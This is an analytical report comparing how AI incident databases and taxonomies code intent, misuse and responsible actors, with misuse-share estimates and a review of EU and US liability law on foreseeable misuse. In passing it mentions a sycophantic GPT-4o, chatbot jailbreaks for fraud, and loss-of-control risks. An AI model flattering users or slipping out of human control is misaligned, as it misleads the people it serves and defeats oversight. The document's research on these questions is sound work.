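Classifying a risk by how it is presented is a sensible way to compare documents, because the researchers want to compare their wording. But an incident involves facts that a news report can get wrong, such as whether a company's engineers knew about a bias. The AI Incident Database still kept the original definitions, in which the entity is whatever "is presented as the main cause of the risk", so a coder who follows them closely will record the journalist's view of what happened. The same event could go under "AI" if the headline was about a racist algorithm and under "human" if it was about a negligent employer.

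Uncertain answers are also less common among the incidents. Intent is "other" for 30% of the repository's risks but for only 12 of the 988 incidents, or about 1%. For entity, the share falls from 20% to less than 1%. News reports are usually more specific than lists of risks, which may explain some of the difference. However, reporters seldom have evidence of what a company knew or wanted, so it is hard to believe that intent was unclear in only 12 cases. The coder, whether a person or a model, seems to have chosen the likelier answer over "other" in doubtful cases. A language model assigns the labels in MIT's own tracker, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident Timeline*.

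Shares from the repository and from the incidents therefore measure different things, even though their labels are the same. The repository's 35% for intentional risks reflects how often authors describe risks that way. A risk that ten frameworks list can count ten times, whether or not it has ever happened. Slattery and colleagues accept that the repository does not capture how likely or severe the risks are, but suggest that regulators could use the shares to design interventions, with training requirements for the risks attributed to humans and technical standards for those attributed to AI. A regulator could reasonably adopt both kinds of intervention, but the shares are not a sound basis for deciding the balance between them. If authors worry more about rogue AI than about careless staff, the shares will reflect that even if careless staff do more damage.

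### Chin's seven dimensions

Chin keeps intent and entity, drops timing and adds five dimensions. Competency is whether the harm comes from a system's success or its failure. Polarity is whether it comes from a single agent or several interacting ones. Linearity separates a simple chain of events from the feedback loops and cascades of a complex system. Reach is whether the consequences fall on those involved in the activity or on outsiders. Order is whether a harm is a direct effect of AI or follows from an earlier effect, as when mass unemployment leads to political instability.

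Chin applies the dimensions to six catastrophic risks. "Variable" means that the risk doesn't depend on any particular value.

| Risk | Intent | Competency | Entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | Intentional | Competent | Humans |
| Cyberattack | Intentional | Competent | Variable |
| Sudden loss of control | Variable | Competent | AI |
| Gradual loss of control | Unintentional | Variable | Variable |
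| Environmental damage | Unintentional | Variable | Variable |
| Geopolitical conflict | Unintentional | Variable | Variable |

Competency is the most useful addition for classifying incidents. The sycophantic GPT-4o and a Waymo car in a closed lane would both be "AI", "unintentional" and "after deployment" in the MIT taxonomy. In Chin's scheme, GPT-4o counts as competent because it was good at pleasing people, though in a way nobody should have wanted, while the car counts as incompetent. This is close to the difference between a side effect and a malfunction, which the MIT taxonomy has no field for.

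Competency also makes it possible to describe a loss of control without deciding what an AI intends. In Chin's account, a sudden takeover requires an AI that can make and carry out plans that end in catastrophe, but the AI doesn't have to intend the catastrophe. The MIT taxonomy has no such option. The documents in its repository present 52% of the risks about AI pursuing conflicting goals as intentional and 14% as unintentional, with the other 34% unclear or mixed. Some of this disagreement may come from different uses of the word "intentional" more than from different expectations of what an AI will do.

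Chin's remaining dimensions help distinguish harms that have no single culprit. The last three rows of the table are identical in intent, competency and entity, but the harms differ on the other dimensions. Environmental damage follows a linear path from data centres to emissions. Geopolitical conflict is a non-linear, second-order effect because it arises from the race to develop AI and not directly from any system. Gradual loss of control comes from many agents interacting.

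These gains require a coder to make seven judgments instead of three, and some of them are difficult. Chin describes the reach of a biological attack as "internalized", meaning that the consequences fall mainly on those directly involved in the activity. Most victims of a pandemic would have no connection to the AI or the attackers, so "externalized" seems a better description. Chin acknowledges that the dimensions are subjective. The paper applies them to broad types of risk rather than to hundreds of incidents, where such disagreements would accumulate.

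Neither scheme separates the people involved. A developer who skips a safety check, an employer who ignores a warning and a stranger who attacks the system are all "human". The MIT intent field would at least distinguish the stranger from a developer who expected no harm. But if all three contributed to the same incident, a coder would have to enter them in one record with one answer about intent.

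## How incident databases record intent and the type of actor

Each record in the AI Incident Database has separate core fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the parties harmed or nearly harmed, and the AI systems that played a part. None of these fields covers intent. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) advise editors to leave their own interpretation of intent out of an incident's description. They suggest misuse, failure and security as ways of looking at an incident, but editors don't have to choose between them.

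The AI Incident Database records intent only in optional classifications that outside groups contribute. Its *List of taxonomies* names three in current use: one from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET); the Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) taxonomy; and the MIT taxonomy. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database.

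### CSET's two intent fields

CSET's first classification, described in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, has a field called "Probable level of intent" with three values.

| Value | When it applies | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | The harm arose because the system acted in an unexpected way | 72 |
| Deliberate or expected | The system acted more or less as expected, from the perspective of at least one party responsible for it | 4 |
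| Unclear | The evidence is contradictory or too thin | 24 |

Despite its name, the field records whether the system behaved as expected, not whether anyone wanted the harm. The social media feed would be "deliberate or expected" because it held people's attention as planned, even though the company didn't want anyone to be lonely. The Instagram takeovers were deliberate attacks, but a coder who followed the definitions correctly would probably record them as an "accident", because CSET defines the responsible party as whoever had operational control of the system. That was Meta, which did not expect its system to send codes to strangers.

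CSET's second classification replaces this field with the question "Was the AI intentionally developed or deployed to perform the harm?" Under the definition in the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, annotators record whether the system was designed to do harm and, if so, whether it caused the expected harm or a different one. The answer for the feed is now clearly "no".

But the question covers deployment, while the definition covers only design. A fraudster who clones a voice with an ordinary commercial service has deployed it to do harm, although nobody designed it for that. Annotators will answer "yes" if they follow the question and "no" if they follow the definition. This affects many cases, because most of the misuse that Marchal and colleagues found relied on ordinary tools working well. Under the strict definition, intentional harm would consist mainly of products built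 to do harm, such as nudification apps and surveillance platforms, which is closer to harm as deployed than to misuse.

### Technical causes in GMF

GMF records a system's goal, the technology behind it and the technical failure that led to the harm. The goal is the system's task, such as recognising faces, not what its operator hoped to achieve. Krawczyk and colleagues note that GMF is designed for short or incomplete reports, and that annotators can attach the passage that supports a label. Annotators also mark each label as "known" or "potential".

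This works for malfunctions. In the cloned voice case, an annotator could record the goal and the technology but would have no technical failure to enter, and the entry would not show that a fraudster was involved.

### AIAAIC and the OECD monitor

The AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, has fields for a system's developer, deployer and purpose. The purpose field can mislead readers about intent. Allmendinger and colleagues warn coders not to copy the purpose fields of incident databases, because in misuse cases these often contain the misuser's aim. If a video generator's purpose is listed as "defraud investors", a reader could conclude that its developer built it for fraud, and mistake misuse for harm as deployed.

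The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor groups news reports about the same event. It labels the type of harm, such as physical injury, economic loss or damage to human rights, and separates incidents from hazards. Neither AIAAIC nor the OECD monitor appears to have a field for whether anyone intended the harm.

This matters for research because the monitor is so large. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues compiled, 6,129 came from the monitor and 2,872 from the other two databases combined. They recoded the actors from news articles because the databases define developers and deployers differently.

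### A codebook for purpose and misuse

The codebook that Allmendinger and colleagues released in November 2026 has a field for whether the use that led to the harm fell within the system's intended purpose. A language model does the coding. It first states the intended purpose in one clause, preferably quoting a passage that attributes it to the provider. It then labels the use as within purpose, misuse or unclear. For misuse, it also records whether a deployer, a user or a third party was responsible.

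Coders have to judge the use and not whether the system worked, because the two can vary independently.

| | The system worked | The system failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Within purpose** | A nudification app produces a convincing image | A driverless taxi takes a passenger into a closed lane |
| **Misuse** | A fraudster clones a voice | A user jailbreaks a chatbot to plan a fraud |

A coder who looked only at performance would group the cloned voice with the nudification app, since both products did what their developers built them to do. The field would then record the same thing as a failure field such as GMF's.

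Coders may choose "unclear" only when the articles do not show how someone used the system. If the provider never stated a purpose, coders have to go by what the system is evidently for. This sensibly prevents a provider from making its incidents unclassifiable by publishing no documentation.

The field still does not measure intent. "Within purpose" includes both the taxi in the closed lane, which nobody intended, and the nudification app, whose purpose is harmful. "Misuse" covers both a fraudster and a driver who falls asleep while a driver-assistance system steers. Anyone who wants to count deliberate misuse therefore needs another field for what the person intended.

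Coders also must not decide whether a misuse was reasonably foreseeable, which Allmendinger and colleagues regard as a legal question. The answer depends on what a developer could have expected before the incident, and news articles seldom contain that evidence. Coders also know the outcome, which makes almost any misuse look predictable. Atherton and McGregor warn editors about this hindsight bias. Leaving out foreseeability doesn't change the label, since an incident counts as misuse whether or not the misuse was foreseeable.

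### Who counts as a deployer

In the AI Incident Database, a deployer is anyone who selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system. Atherton and McGregor explicitly include attackers, so the database lists the hackers in the Instagram case as deployers alongside Meta.

Allmendinger and colleagues instead follow the EU AI Act, which doesn't count private users as deployers. They had to decide where private use ends, and they don't count use as private if the person sells the output, runs a scam for money or acts for an organised operation.

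| Person | AI Incident Database | Codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker who exploits Meta's chatbot | Deployer | Third party; Meta is the deployer |
| Student who makes a sexual deepfake of a classmate | Deployer | Private user |
| Gang that runs a deepfake scam | Deployer | Deployer |

The broader definition is reasonable for an archive whose editors want to record everyone who used a system, but a regulator searching its deployer field for organisations to inspect would also find hackers and schoolchildren. The narrower definition also produces odd results. It counts a journalist who tests a chatbot already on the market as a deployer, and does the same for the Stanford researchers who showed that commercial speech recognition made more errors with Black speakers. Under both definitions, someone listed as a deployer may have done nothing wrong.

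### Coding a deepfake advertisement

Suppose unidentified scammers use an unknown tool to make a fake video of a well-known television presenter recommending an investment scheme. They pay a social network to show it as an advertisement, and a retired teacher loses her savings.

| Scheme | Entry for intent, purpose or cause |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, core fields | None |
| CSET, first version | Deliberate or expected |
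| CSET, second version | "Yes" by the question; "no" by the definition, if the tool was an ordinary video generator |
| GMF | Goal: generate a fake video. Technical failure: none |
| AIAAIC | Purpose: making videos, or fraud if the editor enters the scammers' aim |
| OECD monitor | None, but economic and reputational harm |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Intentional, with either "human" or "AI" as the entity |
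| Allmendinger and colleagues | Misuse by a third party |

This is a clear case of deliberate misuse, but only the last entry labels it that way. The first version of CSET's taxonomy comes close, but it would classify a feed that worked as planned the same way.

The codebook also describes the scammers in two ways. Its section on actors classes them as deployers because they used the video generator for money, but its section on misuse defines a third party to include "an attacker or fraudster acting on or through the system". Two careful coders who both understood the case could therefore disagree about how to classify the actor.

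The AI Incident Database's editors would enter "scammers" and "deepfake creators" as deployers, and "generative AI developers" when the toolmaker is unknown. The codebook treats "scammers" as a category rather than a party, so the deployer's status is "unknown". The database's field therefore looks complete while the codebook's looks empty, even though both are based on the same information.

Atherton and McGregor advise editors not to list a platform as a deployer just because it carried the material. But suppose the network's own AI chose the retired teacher as a likely customer for the advertisement. The network deployed that AI to match advertisements to people, so an investigator who focused on that system would code the same loss as within purpose. The codebook requires one answer for the system through which the harm occurred, but here an investigator could reasonably choose either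 of two systems.

### How reliable the labels are

Researchers usually measure agreement between coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Suppose two coders each label 10 of 100 incidents as misuse and agree on 90 of the 100. They agree that five incidents are misuse and that 85 are not. Chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

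CSET has two annotators classify each incident independently, has colleagues review their work, and checks a random selection before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*. That page gives no agreement score, so readers can't tell how often the annotators disagreed about intent.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) provides one of the few measurements of human agreement, though for a different task. It compares how people and a language model decide whether incidents match a particular question. On injuries involving autonomous vehicles, pairs of people averaged a kappa of 0.56, while pairs of a person and the model averaged 0.69. There were only a handful of pairs, too few to show that the model was better, but people did disagree about injuries, which should be easier to identify than intentions.

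In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Mylius (2025) explained that the original tool behind the MIT tracker called the language model Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. The model summarised the reports and assigned the risk labels, including intent, in the first call, and rated the severity of the harms in the second. Mylius withheld the reports' commentary from the second call because it had contributed to misclassifications. The commentary could still influence the intent label, which came from the first call.

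Spot checks in 2025 suggested that the classifier's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. This figure doesn't measure errors in classifying intent. MIT's *Incident View* now describes the classifier's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two independent experts, with an article to follow. This is encouraging, but how much so depends on how well experts agree with each other about intent.

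Allmendinger and colleagues report agreement between their main model and a human coder on 100 incidents, with a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. They also compared the main model with a smaller one in three runs.

| Label | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Provider | 0.86–0.92 |
| Who suffered the harm | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where the harm arose | 0.73–0.80 |
| Deployer | 0.66–0.84 |

The deployer label has the lowest score and the widest range, presumably because it is harder to decide under whose authority someone was using a product than to find out who makes it. The study gives no separate score for purpose and misuse. The 0.92 can't be used as that score because it covers several labels and could hide a weak result on one of them.

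### Unknown perpetrators and alleged facts

A coder can sometimes judge intent without knowing who was responsible. A fake investment advertisement is made deliberately, so the scammers' aim is clear even if the police never find them. The type of actor is harder to establish, since the advertisement could come from a lone fraudster or an organised gang. Names are often missing, as in 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues place under malicious actors and misuse, where no organisation or person is named as provider or deployer.

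The codebook classifies a fabricated political video as disinformation if a campaign, state or named group was behind it. If a single fake spreads and nobody identifies the source, it goes under false or misleading information, which the codebook defines as content that misled someone "without a person intending to deceive". The study counts that category among system failures, so a deliberate deception by an anonymous propagandist can be counted as a system failure. Recording the intent as "unknown" would be more accurate in such cases.

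The AI Incident Database archives public claims without deciding whether they are true. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep words such as "allegedly" even after a settlement if the company admitted nothing, and to drop them once a court or regulator has formally found a violation.

Databases rarely apply this caution to intent labels. CSET's first version requires the facts to be "established or highly likely", whereas Allmendinger and colleagues treat a harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported. Before a verdict on the three people accused of using AI to impersonate executives, a strict CSET annotator might enter "unclear", while a coder using Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook would enter "misuse". If a court then acquits the accused, someone has to correct the "misuse" label. GMF's "known" and "potential" would work well as a status for the intent label.

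## What share of recorded incidents is deliberate misuse

Deliberate misuse probably accounts for around two-fifths of recorded AI incidents, and for more than half of those from 2025. Published figures range from 8% to 61% because researchers have collected different kinds of incidents and defined misuse differently. Most of the records began as news stories, so misuse's share of recorded incidents may differ a lot from its share of all incidents that happened.

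### The main figures

The largest collection is the pool of 9,001 incidents from Allmendinger and colleagues, which runs from January 2016 to early September 2026. Of these, 3,828 (43%) fall under malicious actors and misuse, and another 13% under the failures and limitations of AI systems.

The 43% is only an approximate measure of deliberate misuse. It includes mass surveillance, which can be harm as deployed, and leaves out attacks on AI systems, such as the Instagram takeovers, and one-off political fakes by unidentified makers. So the true share could be higher or lower.

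The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker covers only the AI Incident Database, which held 1,366 incidents in March 2026, according to Krawczyk and colleagues. The initiative tags about half of the database's incidents as intentional. In an earlier version of the tracker, it tagged 51% as intentional and put 35% under malicious actors and 22% under system safety and failures. The 35% came to 426 incidents, which implies a total of about 1,200. Of the 426, 329 were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. For 2025 alone, the share under malicious actors was 57%.

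At least 16% of the incidents (51% minus 35%) were "intentional" but didn't fall under malicious actors. Some of these may be harm as deployed. Others may be harms that someone expected but didn't want, which MIT's definition also counts as intentional. The share under malicious actors is therefore the better guide to deliberate misuse.

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covers 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, all involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Two researchers coded the causes of each incident, allowing more than one, and settled every disagreement by discussion. They found malicious use in 198 incidents (40%), problematic collection or use of data in 86, and undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI in 80. Hallucination, in which a system presents false claims as facts, contributed to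 56 (11%).

These results depend heavily on the type of content the systems produced. Malicious use was the most common cause for images, video and audio, but hallucination was prominent among the 219 incidents involving text. A sample with more video and fewer chatbots would presumably have a higher share of misuse.

Velázquez and colleagues studied 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most harm was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own findings to differences between generative and older AI. That is plausible, but Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, so part of the contrast could come from the method.

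Huwyler classified 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database received between 30 May and 17 November 2025. Misuse accounted for 81 (61%), unreliable outputs for 36 (27%) and supply chain problems for 7. The other six categories, including bias, accounted for the remaining 9. But a sentence in the methods section describes unreliable outputs and biases as the most prevalent failures, so a reader could easily cite the study for the opposite finding. The counts are better evidence, and they match the paper's conclusion.

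Huwyler's 61% is close to MIT's 57% for 2025 but doesn't independently confirm it, because both figures come from the same database and cover overlapping periods. Huwyler also defines misuse more broadly.

| Source | Incidents | What the share counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 9,001, all kinds of AI | Malicious actors and misuse | 43% |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 1,901 of these, with links to US-listed companies | Malicious actors and misuse | 8% |
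| MIT AI Risk Initiative, earlier version | About 1,200, all kinds of AI | Malicious actors | 35% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, earlier version | The same | Intentional cause | 51% |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, earlier version | Those from 2025 | Malicious actors | 57% |
| Li and colleagues | 499, generative AI only | Malicious use | 40% |
| Huwyler | 133, from May to November 2025 | Misuse in a broad sense | 61% |

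### The shift since generative AI

The share of intentional incidents in the AI Incident Database rose every year from 2021 to 2025, according to MIT. The shares involving fraud and a human cause also rose every year, while the share involving a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents.

Before 2023, driverless cars, face recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in recorded incidents. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that deepfake video has since outnumbered all three combined. Reports of malicious actors using AI have risen eightfold since 2022. One likely reason is that almost anyone can make a fake video, while only a few companies can put driverless cars on the road.

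The news site TechRound reports a similar pattern for 2025, based on a count by the publication Cybernews. Of 346 incidents, 179 involved fake audio, video or images and 132 involved fraud, with 107 in both groups.

Booth notes that reports of harm from people's interactions with AI, including delusions that chatbots seem to have encouraged, rose alongside misuse in 2025. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell.

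No comparable misuse share for 2026 seems to be available yet, but the AI Incident Database has kept growing. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counts 108 new entries from November 2025 to January 2026, and a later roundup by Atherton counts 148 from May to July. These periods cover when incidents were added to the database, and some of the events happened earlier, including one in 2020.

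The website *AI Hacking Incidents*, which covers one kind of misuse, lists 289 reported cyberattacks since January 2023 in which attackers used AI or credible evidence suggests they did. It lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. In 79 of the 2026 cases, AI reportedly carried out some of the attack itself, compared with 13 in 2025 and none in 2024.

The site's editors grade the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. They include only publicly reported attacks, and 201 of the 289 come from one independent publisher. The rise could reflect more attacks, more interest in writing about them, or both. The collection can't be used to estimate what share of incidents is deliberate misuse, because every entry is an attack.

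### What reaches the press

Li and colleagues suspect that incident databases over-represent sensational and easily understood events, such as deepfake impersonations, which would make the recorded share of misuse too high. Companies have little reason to publicise faults they find during development, and people who secretly use AI at work or university try not to be noticed.

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to check news-based records against a better source, because California requires companies testing them to report collisions. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two from January 2019 to February 2025. The AI Incident Database never recorded more than four driverless car incidents in a month, while the state recorded as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 would mean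 that they rose and fell together perfectly. Some of the missing collisions may have been too minor to interest a journalist, but the database clearly misses many malfunctions or possible malfunctions.

It also misses much fraud. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* cites an FBI report for 2025 with about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, with losses totaling $632 million. Those complaints, from one country in one year, outnumber the 3,828 misuse incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues found worldwide in more than a decade.

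Even within fraud, the best-known cases aren't typical. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) names a finance worker's $25 million transfer after a fake video call as the most widely reported case of its kind, but finds that voice-clone scams against families make up more of the reported incidents. The press misses both malfunctions and misuse, so it is hard to say whether the recorded share of misuse is too high or too low.

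The press can also amplify what a database publishes. Atherton's roundup of early 2026 called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, a Guardian headline credited a "study" with finding that such fraud was taking place on an industrial scale, although the source was a blog post.

Company disclosures could change the shares even more. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays a September 2026 Axios report about incidents involving AI agents, most of which had caused no known real-world harm. If 20,000 of them were added to the pool of 9,001 and none was misuse, the misuse share would fall from 43% to 13%, even though the number of misuse incidents had not changed. Most of these events would not qualify as incidents under a definition that requires harm, but the AI Incident Database also accepts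 near misses.

### One scam or twenty-eight

Fraudsters reuse successful scams, and editors have to decide when a repeat is a new incident. The AI Incident Database's *Victims of deepfake-enabled fraud* page lists a worldwide investment scheme called "Quantum AI" as one incident with 28 reports. But the database also has separate entries for a single advertisement promoting a Quantum AI scheme and for a 79-year-old woman in Bengaluru who reportedly lost about $40,000 to an investment scam. The OECD's monitor has an even broader entry than the worldwide scheme, titled *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams*.

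The share of incidents classed as misuse can change considerably depending on whether editors group related reports into one incident. Suppose a database holds 100 incidents, 50 of them misuse, and one of those 50 is a fraud scheme with 28 reports. If an editor gives each report its own entry, the database will hold 127 incidents, 77 of them misuse, and the share of misuse will rise from 50% to 61%.

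Allmendinger and colleagues count a continuous episode as one incident, but their instructions are to keep records separate when in doubt. They reason that leaving a duplicate is a smaller error than losing an incident by wrongly merging two records. This is sensible for an archive, but it will tend to raise the misuse share if scams produce more near-identical stories than malfunctions do.

### From 43% to 8%

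The lowest figure, 8%, comes from the same collection as the 43%. To compare incidents with companies' risk filings, Allmendinger and colleagues kept only the 1,901 incidents involving a company that had filed with the US securities regulator both before and after the incident. The share for malicious actors and misuse fell to 8%, while the share for system failures and limitations rose from 13% to 30%. The selection kept about half of the system failures but only about one in 25 of the misuse incidents.

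The share falls partly because fraudsters hide their identities. Removing only the 1,706 misuse incidents with no named provider or deployer would leave 2,122 misuse incidents out of 7,295, or 29%, so anonymity explains less than half of the fall. Many of the named parties are also not US-listed companies. OpenAI, for example, is privately held but is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

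The makers of the tools are often unknown too. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unidentified AI developer, and quotes Atherton explaining that when a scam spreads on Facebook, reporters mention Meta but not the software that produced the fake. Driverless cars are easier to trace because they usually display their operator's name.

Studying only listed companies could make misuse look like a minor problem. Court records may also understate misuse, because a victim needs someone to sue. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study for the insurance trade of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, in which businesses that merely deploy AI barely appear so far.

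### Rates and total harm

Misuse can make up a rising share of incidents without malfunctions becoming rarer. Suppose a database records 100 incidents in one year and 250 in the next, while AI use triples.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 30 (30%) | 150 (60%) |
| Malfunctions | 50 (50%) | 75 (30%) |
| Other incidents | 20 (20%) | 25 (10%) |
| Uses of AI | 10 million | 30 million |
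| Misuse per million uses | 3 | 5 |
| Malfunctions per million uses | 5 | 2.5 |

The malfunction share fell from 50% to 30%, even though there were 25 more malfunctions than before. AI became more reliable, since malfunctions per million uses halved. If use had stayed at 10 million, the malfunction rate would have risen from 5 to 7.5 per million, but the shares would have been the same. A reader therefore can't tell from the shares alone whether AI became more or less reliable.

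Booth reports that incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. At that pace, the number of incidents in a category grows unless its share falls by at least a third in a year. Failures from lack of capability may therefore have increased in number even as their share fell.

Calculating an incident rate requires a measure of use, which seldom exists. For driverless cars, Abraham and colleagues could use the miles that companies reported to California. The number of recorded incidents stayed flat while incidents per million miles seemed to fall, though the fall wasn't statistically significant. For deepfakes, they had to use the number of stars that programmers gave eight open-source tools on the code-sharing site GitHub. Stars are a weak measure of use because someone who bookmarks a tool this way may never open it, or may make thousands of fakes with it.

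Shares also give every incident equal weight. *The Deepfakes We Missed* treats the sexual deepfakes of pupils and others discovered in South Korea in August 2024 as one incident, although the scandal involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims. An advertisement that fooled nobody can also count as one incident. In some collections, most entries involve no actual harm. Kumar and colleagues found actual harm in only 81 of the 336 records (24%) in which a generative AI agent acted, partly because their registry includes demonstrations by researchers.

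Li and colleagues point out that databases define an incident as a single event, so they are likely to miss harms that build up over months or years, such as people losing the habit of thinking critically. Many of these harms would be side effects, so even a database that recorded every event would make misuse look like a larger share of total harm than it is.

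## Foreseeable misuse and the line between developer and user responsibility

A developer can share responsibility for an incident even when it is classified as deliberate misuse. Developers often have a legal duty to anticipate some of the ways people will misuse their products and to do something about them.

### What the EU AI Act asks of developers

The EU AI Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that departs from the purpose stated in the provider's documents and marketing but "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems. Suppose a company sells software that scores job applicants and instructs recruiters to read every application before deciding. A busy recruiter who rejects everyone below 70 points without reading their applications is misusing the software in a way the company should foresee.

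This recruiter is only careless, but the definition does not exclude malice, since fraud and harassment are also foreseeable human behaviour. The 2026 amendment to the Act makes this clear for sexual images. The European Union expects providers of image generators to plan for people deliberately bypassing the safeguards, at least where this takes no significant technical modification.

Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must manage these risks. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider first identifies the foreseeable risks of using the system as intended. It then evaluates the risks of both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and any others that show up in data collected after launch. To address these risks, it should change the design where it can, add safeguards against those that remain, and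 give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

However, the step that requires measures mentions only the risks identified in the first step, which is limited to intended use. On a literal reading, the company would have to assess the recruiter's shortcut but would not have to reduce the risk. A later paragraph requires providers to reduce the risks they have "identified and evaluated", as far as technically feasible. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, also takes the Act to require both anticipating foreseeable misuse and applying state-of-the-art measures. This broader reading makes more sense, because there is little point in assessing a risk that nobody has to reduce. Under either reading, the duty covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information.

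The duty does not bind anyone yet. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products (Leaseurope, *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules*, 2026). Guides written before the amendment often give August 2026 instead.

### When a deployer takes on the developer's duties

Under Article 25 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, a deployer or anyone else becomes a provider if they put their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

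CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to use its assistant Copilot to filter job applications, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs. The company would then take on the provider's duties, including risk management, because it has changed the purpose to a high-risk one. A lawyer quoted in the article calls these provisions a "massive time bomb" because companies might become providers without realising it.

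The rule makes sense in principle because Microsoft can't assess every job its customers might give Copilot, while the employer knows which job it chose. But the employer did not build Copilot and may be unable to test it properly. The 2026 amendment therefore requires the original provider to hand over technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. In return, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that specific system under the Act.

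The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If Microsoft's ban on filtering job applications met that standard, Microsoft would owe the employer no help, and the employer would have all the duties but little of the information. This exception gives employers a good reason to buy software designed for hiring, but it does not help applicants if a manager never reads the terms.

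### The misuse defence in US product law

The AI Act regulates companies, whereas someone who has already been hurt usually wants compensation. In the US, a manufacturer sued for product liability can argue that the customer misused the product. The details vary by state, but this defence usually depends on whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the misuse.

*LeBouef v. Goodyear*, a federal appeal decided in 1980 under Louisiana law, shows that a user's misuse does not always excuse the manufacturer. A man who had been drinking drove a Ford-made Mercury Cougar at more than 100 miles an hour, and the tread separated from a tyre that was not safe above 85. Ford had marketed the car partly on its speed, so it had little basis to claim that it could not foresee such fast driving. The court held that customers should have received an adequate warning about the tyres.

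Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if the manufacturer proves that it was "so highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable, and that it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Misuse that does not meet this standard can still reduce what the manufacturer pays. If a jury puts a customer's loss at $1 million and finds the customer 30% at fault, the manufacturer owes $700,000.

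It is less clear that a chatbot is a product, since these rules were developed for physical goods. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model state law that would settle the question by treating developers as the manufacturers of their most advanced models. The draft would also void contracts that shift a developer's liability to other businesses.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

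Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, covers products marketed from 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update can bring them under the new directive. Injured people must prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the developer was careless.

Courts judge whether a product is defective partly by its reasonably foreseeable use. Under the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of attention or children's predictable behaviour. This may be narrower than the AI Act's definition, because a fraudster's conduct is easy to foresee but plainly unreasonable. The difference matters less because a product is also defective if it lacks the safety that other laws require.

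The directive treats a stranger's misconduct differently from the injured person's own. Suppose a defect in a home robot lets a hacker take control and cause an injury worth €100,000 in compensation. The hacker's role does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If the victim is the robot's owner and was injured partly through their own carelessness, a court could reduce the award, for example to €70,000.

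Many AI harms fall outside the directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as when a family loses its savings to a scam that uses a cloned voice. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring claims based on fault, but withdrew it. Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

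| Rule | How it treats misuse | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers must evaluate foreseeable misuse | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, intimate images and child sexual abuse material | Providers need safeguards that allow for foreseeable misuse | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | A product must be safe for foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable | To products marketed from 9 December 2026 |
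| California product law | Misuse is a complete defence only if it was extraordinary and unforeseeable | Already |

### What a general-purpose model is for

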